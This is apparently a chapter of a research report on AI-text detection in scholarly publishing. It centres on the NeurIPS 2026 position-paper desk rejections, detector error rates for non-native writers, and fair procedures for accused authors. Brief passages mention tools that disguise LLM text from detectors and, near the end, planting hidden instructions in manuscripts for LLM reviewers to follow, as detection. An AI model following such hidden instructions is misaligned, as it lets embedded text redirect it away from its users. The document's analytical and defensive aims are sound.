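The NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track is the most fully documented case of a venue rejecting papers based on detector scores. Position papers argue for a view, usually without reporting new experiments. In early June, the track's chairs published its rule, their tests of the detector and the thresholds in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026).

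Under the rule, authors could use AI tools in the research, but people had to write the final paper substantially themselves, with AI "used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI, if at all, and attest that they had followed the rule. The penalty could extend to any work they had submitted to the track. NeurIPS's main programme had a different LLM policy, and the track made authors responsible for knowing which one applied to them.

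The chairs reasoned that AI text is often slick and can depart from what its authors meant, so submitting it shifts the work of checking it onto unpaid reviewers. They thought little justified this in argumentative work, but conceded that a careful author could verify every line and use the AI only to rephrase.

To see whether authors were complying, the chairs ran version 3.3.2 of Pangram on the submissions, under an agreement that the company would retain no data. By default, this version splits a paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose estimated probability of containing AI text exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so, as the chairs warned, a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote the whole paper.

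Pangram gave 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. This surprised the chairs, who knew of audits that put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. They ran Pangram on papers from two comparable venues. One was FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, whose papers are close in style to many position papers. The other was NeurIPS's own track for datasets and benchmarks, renamed Evaluations and Datasets in 2026.

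| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Evaluations and Datasets 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Datasets and Benchmarks 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

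(The chairs count 971 position papers here and 969 elsewhere.)

These comparisons make it hard to believe that Pangram simply mistakes argumentative prose for AI text. If it did, the FAccT papers from 2022, written before ChatGPT, should have shown some of the same effect, and the 2025 position papers should have scored about as high as those from 2026. The low scores of FAccT 2025 are weaker evidence because those papers had been accepted, whereas the NeurIPS figures describe submissions. At *Organization Science*, too, papers that passed review scored much lower than submissions overall.

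### Shorter windows

Because each long window gets a single label, an author who let a chatbot rewrite two sentences on every page could in principle score very high. The chairs therefore tried shorter windows of about 100 and 50 words. To test how much detection they would lose with these, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers.

| Window | Average score of the ten ChatGPT papers | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more |
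|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 42.7% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 | 12.7% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 of 10 | Not reported |

They settled on 100 words. Measured this way, only 2.16% of submissions scored 100%, though 62.3% still scored at least 50%.

The change cut the number of papers at 90% or above from about 414 to about 123. The other 290 or so were not necessarily false alarms, because three of the ten papers that ChatGPT wrote entirely also dropped below 90%. With only ten papers, the true share of fully generated papers that would score below that threshold could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The chairs deliberately accepted lower recall to make a high score harder to reach by accident.

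They then tested how Pangram treats different kinds of AI help by having GPT-5.5 work on one random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers. They classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible; heavy line editing, restructuring, translation and several rounds of alternating human and AI revision as borderline; and writing from a one-sentence plan or changing the argument as clearly impermissible. Pangram flagged the impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones, though it is unclear from the chairs' summary whether "permissible" includes the borderline group. When the LLM completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the LLM had written 20% or less.

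### Who was rejected

The chairs combined the score with two other kinds of information, the authors' declarations and their pattern of submissions.

| Score | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected, no appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another desk rejection | Rejected, no appeal | 79 |
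| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected, no appeal | 22 |
| 80% to below 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence by 15 June | 123 |

That makes 178 outright rejections (18.4% of submissions) and 123 demands for evidence (12.7%). "No appeal" meant none "under standard circumstances".

About 123 submissions (12.7%) scored 90% or more on 100-word windows, and the chairs rejected them outright. Another 123 (also 12.7%) scored between 80% and 90% and got the chance to supply evidence. The two groups are easy to confuse because their figures match.

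The chairs also don't explain why the decision table lists only 77 papers at 90% or more when about 123 scored that high. The scores can't come from the default windows, because about 414 papers reached 90% on those and the chairs acted on only 301. Most likely, the chairs counted each paper once and put the other 46 in the groups with a suspicious submission pattern or no declared AI use, which are large enough to include them. If so, they rejected every paper at 90% or above, plus about 55 below it.

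By the same arithmetic, about 300 of the roughly 604 submissions with at least half their windows flagged went ahead without any penalty. Their scores were below 80%, and their authors had declared some AI use. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes the rejected 18% as papers "detected by Pangram as fully AI-generated", which overstates the finding. On the windows the chairs used, only about 21 papers scored 100%, and some of the rejected ones may have scored barely over half.

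### What the tests could rule out

The FAccT papers from 2022 are the best evidence that the detector doesn't wrongly flag honest authors. None of the 159 reached a score of 50%, which is far below the main thresholds. But with a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3/159, or about 1.9%, which would mean about 18 wrong flags among 969 papers.

The number of false flags would be somewhat lower in practice, since not all 969 papers followed the rule. Even 18 would be a small part of the 279 or more papers that scored 80% or above, so precision would still be about 94%. If Pangram's own audits are right that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, the expected number of false flags is 0.1. The control group can't show whether there were no false flags or 18, but most flags would be correct either way.

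This reassurance applies only to text written and edited without a chatbot, because the FAccT papers predate ChatGPT. The track allowed copy-editing with AI, and an honest author in 2026 may well have used it. The FAccT papers can't show how often Pangram flags human-written papers that a chatbot has copy-edited. The chairs also tested these papers with Pangram's default windows, and they report no false-positive check on whole papers with the 100-word windows used to decide the cases.

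The evidence on copy-edited text is the test on ten passages, none of which was flagged. The true rate of false flags could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of no flags in ten passages (0.74¹⁰). A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of polished passages, the rate measured on reviews, would flag none of ten about three times in four. To show that the rate was below 1%, the chairs would have needed about 300 passages for each kind of editing. That would have been practical, because the passages were 100 words long and an LLM did the editing.

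The 26% rate applies to single passages, though, while the decisions depended on whole papers. Suppose Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of copy-edited windows, independently of one another. A 7,000-word paper has 70 windows of 100 words, so about 18 would be flagged, for a score of 26%. A score of 80% would require 56 flagged windows, which is more than ten standard deviations above the average. For a copy-edited paper to cross the threshold by mistake, errors would have to be concentrated in that paper.

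### Errors that cluster in one author's paper

That would happen if an author's style or chatbot set off the detector throughout, and an average error rate hides it. Imagine that Pangram flags 3% of copy-edited windows overall. Here are two ways that could come about:

- Every author faces the same 3% chance in each window. A 70-window paper then has about two flagged windows, and practically no honest paper ever reaches 80%.
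- For 2% of authors, 90% of windows are flagged, and for everyone else about 1.2% are. Nearly all the papers by that unlucky 2% then score above 80%. If all 969 submissions were honest and copy-edited, that would be about 19 papers.

The chairs' test can't distinguish these because it took one passage from each of ten papers, and clustering shows up only when a test scores many windows by the same person. The FAccT control did that for untouched text and found no paper with half its windows flagged, which makes an extreme version of the style problem unlikely for people who write without a chatbot. Copy-edited text could be tested the same way by polishing whole papers from before ChatGPT and scoring them with the 100-word windows.

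Pangram's errors are certain to cluster somewhat, because its error rate on polished text depends on the chatbot, and an author probably uses the same one throughout a paper. But the highest rate in the tests on peer reviews was 5.5%, far too low to produce a score of 80%.

Saha and colleagues, who raised the problem of clustering, take a view of the NeurIPS rejections that is fairly close to the chairs'. They write that their results on polished reviews need not contradict the decisions, and they credit the chairs' safeguards, including the smaller windows and the checks on declarations. But they warn against applying their 3% figure to whole papers, whether to defend the rejections or to criticize them.

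Clustering matters even more for the 79 papers that the chairs rejected at 80% because of the authors' other submissions. By the odds formula, a second flagged paper is strong extra evidence if the detector's errors on the two papers are unrelated. But if an author's prose sets off the detector, it will flag both papers for the same reason, and the second flag adds almost nothing. Under this condition, five coauthors could also lose their right to appeal because one of them had another paper rejected, even if the other four had never seen that paper.

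Someone who lets a chatbot write one paper is likely to do it again, so submitting several solo papers to one track in one year is a fair reason for scrutiny, and one that doesn't depend on prose style. But the number of submissions justifies only a closer look at the paper, and here it removed the author's chance to answer.

### What the critics say

After corresponding with the track's leadership, one author whose paper it had rejected posted about the case on Reddit's machine-learning forum as Asleep-Requirement13, calling the detector "uncalibrated" in the title. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, an LLM-written summary from a news aggregator, the author argued that false positives made Pangram an unreliable basis for such decisions. The author also ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%.

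According to *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers*, the researcher S. Berezin made a related complaint on LinkedIn, objecting that nobody had validated the detector on academic machine-learning writing before using it to reject papers. The article gives the 69% as the figure for a rejected paper, but in the account of the Reddit post it is for a paper by one of the chairs.

The detector was tested on passages and on control papers from FAccT, so "never validated" is too strong. But nobody knows which of the 969 submissions broke the rule, so nobody can compute the detector's recall, false-positive rate or precision on them. The control papers came from another conference and an earlier period, and the chairs don't report whether scores differed between authors with different first languages. The chairs could have partly filled this gap by asking a random sample of authors, including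 some with low scores, for their drafts, which would have given them a few dozen submissions with a known history.

The scores on the chairs' own papers are less damaging than they look. As the Reddit author acknowledges, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that AI wrote a paper, but it doesn't show that AI didn't, either. The chairs may have used a chatbot on papers for venues that allowed it. Unless the papers predate ChatGPT, outsiders can't tell whether the 69% score was an error. It was also below the 80% at which the track acted without further evidence, and scores on longer windows tend to be higher than on the 100-word windows the track used. Still, the exercise shows that established researchers' papers can get middling scores. Under its lowest threshold, the track would have rejected a paper that scored 69% if its authors had declared no AI use.

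That threshold is the most awkward part of the scheme. The track asked authors to declare their AI use so that it wouldn't have to guess, but then used the detector to decide which declarations were false, and treated a false declaration as an aggravating factor. Suppose two papers both score 55%, one by an author who used a chatbot and says so, and the other by an author who truthfully declares using none. The first paper goes to review, while the track rejects the second without appeal because it treats the score as showing that the declaration is false. An author who used a chatbot heavily and admitted to a little would have been safer than one who used none.

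In the chairs' defence, the detector is most accurate for authors who used no chatbot, so most of the 22 papers in this group probably did have false or missing declarations. But the group includes people who left the declaration blank, and it would also include an author who had a chatbot fix the grammar and thought that didn't count as "use". With only 22 papers, asking authors first would have taken the chairs very little work.

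The article that reports Berezin's complaint also objects that authors can't audit the system used to judge them, because Pangram is a private company's product. The chairs published more than most venues do, including the Pangram version, the window sizes and every threshold, so anyone could rerun the analysis for as long as the company offered that version.

Under the same article's proposal, a score would only prompt a person to question the author and read the flagged passages. The track did this for the 123 papers in the 80–90% band. Extending it to all 301 would have required a small team of chairs to read up to 178 more sets of evidence. That would have been a real burden, though still a limited one compared with the peer review of several hundred papers.

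### Who has to prove what

Universities and journals that suspect misconduct normally have to prove it. The track instead put the burden of proof on authors, and the chairs defended this openly. Their main reason is that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly often can't be told apart from authors who break the rule. Someone has to do the extra work of distinguishing them, and the chairs thought it "inappropriate for the research community as a whole to bear the cost". Authors who keep AI out of their final drafts spare reviewers that work. The chairs argued that authors who use it heavily should keep records and show them on request. They also felt unable to rely on declarations alone because so many submissions appeared to break the rule.

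This argument gets stronger as precision rises. When nearly every flagged author has broken the rule, asking all of them for evidence inconveniences few honest people. At the 39% precision calculated above for a conference with a 2% base rate, most of the authors asked would be innocent. Judging by the chairs' figures, their track seems to have a high base rate, so their position is more defensible there than as a general model for journals.

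The audit trail is weaker on fairness. The rule that authors agreed to required them to declare their AI use and attest to it. The text the chairs reproduce includes no instruction to keep dated drafts. The chairs called the audit trail a new approach and expect it to become the default in future years. Authors learned of it after they had submitted, and had about two weeks to produce a version history from before and after the AI edits. Most researchers in the Oxford University Press survey kept no record of their AI use. An honest author who had overwritten the early drafts would have had little to show, so a missing record is poor evidence that an author broke the rule. A venue that wants authors to carry the burden of proof can say so in the call for papers.

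The appeal was also closed to some authors who should have been able to use it. Authors whose papers scored between 80% and 90% could appeal if they had declared some AI use and had no suspicious pattern of submissions. Authors whose papers reached 90% could not, although the chairs had no test showing that copy-edited papers stay below that level. Strong evidence is a good reason to expect an appeal to fail, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear it, because the only way to discover that a detector consistently misjudges someone is to look at that person's drafts.

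The results of the 123 requests would be the nearest thing to ground truth for this pool. If dozens of authors had produced convincing histories, precision in the 80–90% band would have been poor, which would also cast doubt on the papers rejected at 80% without appeal. If hardly any had, the thresholds would look sound, although a missing history wouldn't prove misuse, because some honest authors would have withdrawn or lacked records. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the totals of 178 and 123 but gave no outcomes. The organisers don't appear to have published any since, and the conference opens in Sydney on 6 December.

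## When honest authors are flagged

NeurIPS hasn't said how many of the authors it questioned turned out to have followed the rule, and journals rarely publish such figures. Tests on text of known origin give a better idea of which honest authors are at risk. Honest authors can be wrongly suspected in two ways. Sometimes a detector flags text written without a chatbot. At other times an author uses a chatbot for something the journal allows, such as translation or language editing, and an editor takes the flag as proof of a violation. Better detectors make fewer errors on human text, but they can't stop an editor from misinterpreting a flag on permitted use, because the detector may be right that a chatbot changed the words.

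### The English-test essays

Concern about non-native writers goes back mainly to a 2023 paper by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 were not flagged by any.

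People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their next word easier to predict. Many early detectors relied mainly on low perplexity, a measure of this predictability, so they flagged plain English as chatbot text. The researchers tested this by having ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a richer, more native-sounding vocabulary. The average false-positive rate fell to 12%, which suggests that honest students could reduce their risk of being flagged by using a chatbot. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%.

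The effect on perplexity also appeared in scientific prose. Among 1,574 papers accepted for ICLR 2023, all submitted before ChatGPT's release, abstracts from countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity than the others, even when the papers had similar review scores.

But the samples were small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model by 2023. The two groups of writers also differed in age and task as well as language background, since the TOEFL essays were exam practice and the American essays were schoolwork. The 61% is a good reason to distrust detectors of that generation, but it shouldn't be read as the error rate on manuscripts today.

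### Whether the gap has closed

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same two sets of essays through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so this time something else about the essays must have caused the errors.

Researchers compared native and non-native writers of Czech and found that detectors had no consistent bias against either group. The non-native essays were less predictable, apparently because mistakes in Czech's complicated word endings outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary. Bias therefore depends on the language as well as the detector. However, the detector Plagramme flagged 4% of Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, which predate ChatGPT. That is a high rate for a journal that wants to screen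 every submission.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three tools on 72 journal abstracts published in 2021 or earlier. Half of the abstracts were by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries. The table shows the false-positive rates from all these English tests.

| Test | Detector | Non-native group | Native group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, essays | Average of seven | 61.2% | 5.2% |
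| Al Ali and colleagues, same essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
| Pratama, abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| | ZeroGPT | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| | DetectGPT (an online tool) | 36.1% | 27.8% |

With 36 abstracts in each group, GPTZero's false-positive rate could still be as high as 8%. A much larger sample supports the low figure, though it consists of application essays, not papers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports the results of running GPTZero on almost 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. GPTZero flagged virtually none from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT came into use. The researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, but the applications came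 from the university.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) also found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They didn't separate native from non-native authors. Still, the gap between them seems to have mostly closed for these two detectors on text written without any chatbot help, and the 61% figure is outdated evidence against them.

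In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) had access to the original and edited versions of 135,389 documents by non-native writers from an English-editing company. About half came from its academic editing service. On documents from before ChatGPT, 13 free, openly available detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four simple methods based on word probabilities flagged nearly everything.

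Some of that spread comes from applying the same threshold, 0.5, to every detector, though it suits some much better than others. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) configured Binoculars on a mixture of AI text and essays by German and Spanish speakers, then tested it on such essays, and its accuracy was only 68%. An editor who runs a free detector on its default settings can't know which of these results to expect.

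Park and colleagues could also measure how human editing affects detectors' scores, since the company forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting. Professional editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32%, but lowered the rate for another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. So an author who pays a person to correct the English may become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the journal uses. One of the three researchers works for the editing company, and they tested no commercial detectors.

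Autistic writers may also be at risk. Some report that readers and detectors mistake their prose for a chatbot's. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts and found that a detector flagged 1.9% of those from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI had built the detector for GPT-2, and posting in an autism forum only roughly indicates that someone is autistic. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a current detector would classify an autistic researcher's manuscript.

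Detectors often make different mistakes, so a second detector is a sensible check when one flags an author who never used a chatbot. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open detector flagged 1,593 pages in the human control group, and Pangram 4 flagged none of them. A second check helps much less if the author used a chatbot with permission, because both detectors may pick up the same editing.

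### When the author had permission

Language editing with a chatbot can turn a low AI-detection score into a high one. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk*, took research letters from a dermatology journal and asked ChatGPT to improve their readability and flow while preserving the meaning. GPTZero had classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human. It flagged 75% to 85% of the polished versions as AI-generated, though it was highly confident about only 15% to 25%. In ten letters that scored 100% after polishing, the researchers found that ChatGPT had changed the meaning of two or three sentences on average, errors that a detector's score would not have located.

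Pratama had two chatbots polish the 72 abstracts. GPTZero rated 18 of the 72 polished texts by non-native authors (25%) as 100% AI, compared with 8 of the 72 by native authors (11%). The difference is worrying because every author received the same kind of help. But each abstract counts twice, once per chatbot, which weakens the evidence, and the other two tools showed no significant gap. The choice of chatbot made a bigger difference. GPTZero gave the maximum score to 28% of the texts polished by Gemini and 8% of those polished by ChatGPT.

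Both studies use an author's institution to guess whether English is the author's native language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, point out that many researchers in the United States grew up or trained elsewhere. Misclassifying authors this way would usually make a real gap between the two groups look smaller.

Karr and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after an LLM had refined them, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Their conclusion that honest editing now carries more risk than deliberate evasion goes too far, because their prompt asked the LLM to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, and they say themselves that this isn't a test of grammar correction. When Saha and colleagues told their LLMs to preserve a review's content and structure, Pangram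 labelled only about 3% of the results "AI". The risk for an author who polishes a manuscript probably depends more on how much the chatbot rewrites than on the author's intent.

Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts, but only 2% of those in chemistry. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which could put the humanities at a disadvantage. Yet neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013 to 2015, so the field's ordinary prose doesn't seem to be the cause. Theologians may now use chatbots more for their abstracts, or the detectors may react more strongly when a chatbot edits that kind of prose, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

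Even a detector with no bias against a group's own writing can accuse that group more often. Suppose it flags 3% of polished papers and no untouched ones. If 80% of non-native authors and 40% of native authors have a chatbot polish their English, it will flag 2.4% of the non-native authors and 1.2% of the native ones, although all of them followed the rule. The gap in chatbot use is real, though its size varies. Isley and colleagues found that 69% of international applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic ones. At *Organization Science*, author teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the native language also used AI more. Gartenberg and colleagues found that using it didn't help these teams in review and may have hurt them.

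Authors who draft in another language and have a chatbot translate the paper are in the hardest position. No human-written English version exists, so the English text is correctly flagged as chatbot-written. Only the original draft can show that the ideas and argument are the author's own.

### Accusations on record

The best-known wrongful accusation in publishing came from a peer reviewer, not a detector. The ecologist E. M. Wolkovich described it in a *Nature* column of February 2024, which Dementia Researcher reprinted. One reviewer called a paper that Wolkovich had written with several colleagues "obviously ChatGPT". The handling editor had no view on whether that was true but found the writing style unusual. Wolkovich hadn't used ChatGPT for any of the manuscript.

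Wolkovich's longer account, *I’ve been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), adds that the review was only 150 words long and that nobody explained what was unusual about the style. Within two days of receiving the reviews, Wolkovich had begun collecting evidence from the paper's version history, but decided against sending it, partly because authors shouldn't have to prove they didn't use a chatbot. A senior editor later suggested changes to make the text sound less like ChatGPT. One of the phrases in question was "the tyranny of terroir", which a chatbot would be unlikely to produce by default.

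The journal allowed authors to use ChatGPT if they disclosed it, and the reviewer saw nothing wrong with such help. But the authors hadn't declared any, so the reviewer's remark amounted to accusing them of concealing it. The editor passed the remark on without asking the reviewer for evidence or the authors for an explanation.

Publicly documented cases that began with a detector score are harder to find, probably because peer review is confidential and a journal can reject a manuscript for many reasons. The position papers that NeurIPS rejected are the largest known group. The public complaints described earlier challenge the detector's reliability, but they don't establish whether any particular paper broke the rule. Determining that would require the drafts, which the track didn't request in the 178 cases it rejected outright.

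Giving up detectors wouldn't end false accusations, because people would still guess. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays were written by a person or by AI. GPTZero had classified about half of the essays as AI-written and half as human. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI-written, GPTZero had classified 68% the same way. If GPTZero was right, people wrote about a third of the essays the officers suspected, and that share would be larger in a pool with fewer AI essays. There is no obvious reason to expect reviewers who are sure they can spot a chatbot to do better.

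### What a false alarm costs

The harm from suspicion itself is one of the few that researchers have measured. The admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for essay quality, the applicant's background and whether GPTZero flagged the essay. An honest applicant whose prose seemed artificial would therefore have received a lower mark too. The adjustment may have missed some real weaknesses in those essays, and admissions differs from journal review, but editors and reviewers also form an impression of the prose before they reach the results.

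Studies also provide evidence that authors have an incentive to write differently. Richer vocabulary reduced the early detectors' false alarms from 61% to 12%. After Karr and colleagues ran LLM-written abstracts through a commercial disguising tool, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. But Saha and colleagues found that a different tool made GPTZero far more likely to flag polished reviews, so an author who uses one may not be protected. Nobody has measured how many researchers change their style or disguise their text out of fear. Wolkovich's account of the editor's suggestions is direct evidence that journals sometimes ask authors to change their style.

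Other harms are known only from reports. Wolkovich describes being embarrassed, spending time gathering proof and consulting colleagues, and deciding to log all future writing every day. An author whose conference paper is rejected must wait for next year's meeting or start again elsewhere, and the delay can matter a great deal to a doctoral student about to look for a job. An accusation can also damage trust between co-authors, since most can't know how a colleague wrote a section. These harms are plausible, but no one has counted the honest authors who suffer them.

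The effect on disclosure is also uncertain. Times Higher Education reported He and Bu's suggestion that authors may not declare chatbot use because they fear stricter scrutiny, bias in peer review or harm to their reputation. Many researchers in the Oxford University Press survey had similar worries. Neither study tested whether fear of a false accusation stopped anyone from making a declaration, and confusion over the rules could explain much of the non-disclosure. Still, declaring light polishing gives the editor a reason to look more closely at a text that might otherwise go unnoticed, and fewer authors will make declarations if journals treat them as grounds for suspicion.

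### How an author can answer

An accused author can offer dated drafts or a version history, along with other evidence of the work. Each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion, and any of it can be misleading.

| Evidence | What it supports | Who may lack it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic version history in an online editor | The text grew gradually | People who write offline, by hand or by dictation | Retype a chatbot's answer |
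| Saved versions in Git, a program that tracks changes to files | Successive versions existed | Most authors outside technical fields | Save chatbot text in stages, or backdate the versions |
| Drafts emailed to colleagues | That version existed on that date | Authors who work alone | Send chatbot text as a draft |
| Notes, data and analysis files | The author did the research | Authors whose work needs few of them | Have a chatbot write the notes |
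| Original-language or unpolished draft, with the chatbot conversation | The chatbot edited or translated existing ideas | Anyone who overwrote the draft or deleted the chat | Have a chatbot produce the "original" too |
| Papers from before ChatGPT | The flagged style is the author's own | New researchers, and those who used to publish in another language | Have a chatbot imitate the old papers |
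| A conversation about the work | The author understands it | Nervous speakers, or those less fluent in English | Study the paper beforehand |

The most convincing evidence that an author wrote the text predates the dispute and is held by someone else. An author can set the date on a saved version in Git, but would find it much harder to alter a three-month-old email in a co-author's inbox. A draft from before ChatGPT's release is nearly conclusive for the passages it contains. Drafts from after the release show that the text developed over time, but an author could have pasted each version from a chatbot.

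Version histories deter casual cheating but don't stop a determined cheater, who can retype a 7,000-word chatbot-written paper in about three hours. An editor should look for changes that someone copying a finished text has no reason to make, such as an abandoned argument, a paragraph that moves twice, or a result that changes after a new analysis. A cheater could have a chatbot invent these changes too, but that takes more planning.

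The absence of such a history proves little. One reader who commented on the Times Higher Education report had used voice-recognition software for many years because of a disability. Dictated text can appear in a file in large blocks, as pasted text does. People who draft on paper or in an offline program leave similar gaps. Accepting only an online version history would favour certain working habits, so journals should also accept photographs of handwritten pages, old files and statements from colleagues.

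The evidence an author needs depends on the accusation. An author who says no chatbot was involved needs to show how the English text came about. An author who used one with permission needs the draft from before the edit, so that someone can compare the versions and check that the chatbot added no ideas. NeurIPS followed this principle when it requested evidence that included an analysis showing that the AI edits introduced no new substance and that people had then checked them.

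Discussing the work with an author helps most when the journal doubts that the author did the research. An author who can explain why one analysis replaced another, or what went wrong with a sample, was probably involved. But a conversation gives little evidence of who wrote the sentences, and a paper mill's customer can prepare by studying the paper. The questions should cover the research, not vocabulary, because forgetting a word in one's own paper is normal. Authors who find spoken English difficult should be able to answer in writing or bring an interpreter.

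### What a fair procedure contains

A journal can't eliminate detector errors, but it can avoid punishing authors because of them. Before writing to the author, the editor should identify the rule that applied on the day of submission and check whether the suspected conduct would break it. In Wolkovich's case, this would have replaced a vague charge about style with a question about a missing declaration. If a reviewer raises the suspicion, the editor should ask which passages prompted it, and leave the accusation out of the reviewer's report if the reviewer can't say.

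The author then needs notice, with time to reply and a description of what would count as an answer. An editor might write:

> A detector classified 31 of the 70 passages in your manuscript as AI-generated. We attach the passages, the scores and the detector's version number. Our policy requires authors to declare AI drafting but not AI language editing. Could you tell us how you wrote these passages, and whether any person or software edited or translated them? Drafts or notes in any language would help. We have not reached a decision and would be grateful for a reply within 30 days.

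The letter presents the evidence without assuming guilt, and it gives an honest author something to respond to, unlike a bare percentage, which the author can't examine. Chambers and Kelley note that plagiarism software points to a source that anyone can check, whereas an AI detector doesn't. Showing the flagged passages partly makes up for this. They may turn out to be a standard description of a method, a section that a hired editor rewrote, or text that the PDF conversion garbled.

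A person should then decide, after reading the passages and the author's reply. An editor who only confirms that the score exceeds a threshold hasn't really made a decision. The editor needs to weigh the detector's known error rate on that kind of text, the author's records and any other evidence in the file, and explain the result in writing. Opinions differ on how much a score should count. Matsubara (2025), in *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, cites the World Association of Medical Editors as saying that journals should have detectors to check for excessive reliance on AI. Liang and colleagues warned against using detectors for evaluation at all. Karr and colleagues would allow a score as one input, alongside drafts, declarations and the author's own explanation. Their position seems the most defensible now that the best detectors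 rarely flag text untouched by AI.

The author should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. An appeal can correct simple mistakes, such as applying the wrong version of a policy. To check whether the detector consistently misjudges the author, the appeal editor can run a second detector and look at the author's earlier papers. If the journal accepts the author's explanation, it should tell everyone who heard the accusation, including the reviewers.

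Most of this follows from what COPE already recommends for other kinds of suspected misconduct. Under its flowcharts for plagiarism and invented data, the editor raises the concern with the author before deciding, and contacts the author's institution if the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes. COPE also expects journals to have a process for complaints and appeals. The COPE forum advises handling undisclosed AI use like other integrity concerns, which leads to the same steps. The flowcharts don't cover how much weight a detector score deserves, so each journal has to decide that itself and should publish its decision.

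By this standard, Wolkovich's journal accused the authors without giving them evidence, and the NeurIPS track rejected 178 submissions without first questioning their authors. Volunteers may not have time to question every flagged author, and a journal with hundreds of flagged manuscripts would face the same problem. But the first letter can be a template, many guilty authors will withdraw or not reply, and the editor only has to examine evidence from authors who reply. If that is still too much work, the journal should raise its threshold and question fewer authors.

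## Catching machine-written peer reviews

A reviewer wrongly accused Wolkovich of using a chatbot, but reviewers use chatbots too. A suspicious review is harder to investigate than a suspicious manuscript because it is a few hundred words long and has no underlying data for an editor to request. But conferences and journals supply the file that the reviewer reads, so they can plant an instruction in it that a person won't notice and an LLM will probably follow.

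### Why reviewers use chatbots and what is at stake

Large conferences now need a great deal of unpaid reviewing. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026 and a follow-up survey answered by 1,486 of its reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of particular papers). Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses of an LLM often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about the rules. About 76% of those who had used an LLM said it saved time, and just as many thought it improved their reviews, although people can overestimate how much AI helps them.

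Uploading a manuscript to a chatbot may breach confidentiality. ICML let authors require that their reviewers use no LLM, provided they accepted the same restriction in their own reviewing, and authors on 29% of main-track papers did so. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook not to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". That wording leaves room for a sanctioned one, and NeurIPS set up an experiment that gives some volunteers an LLM inside the reviewing website.

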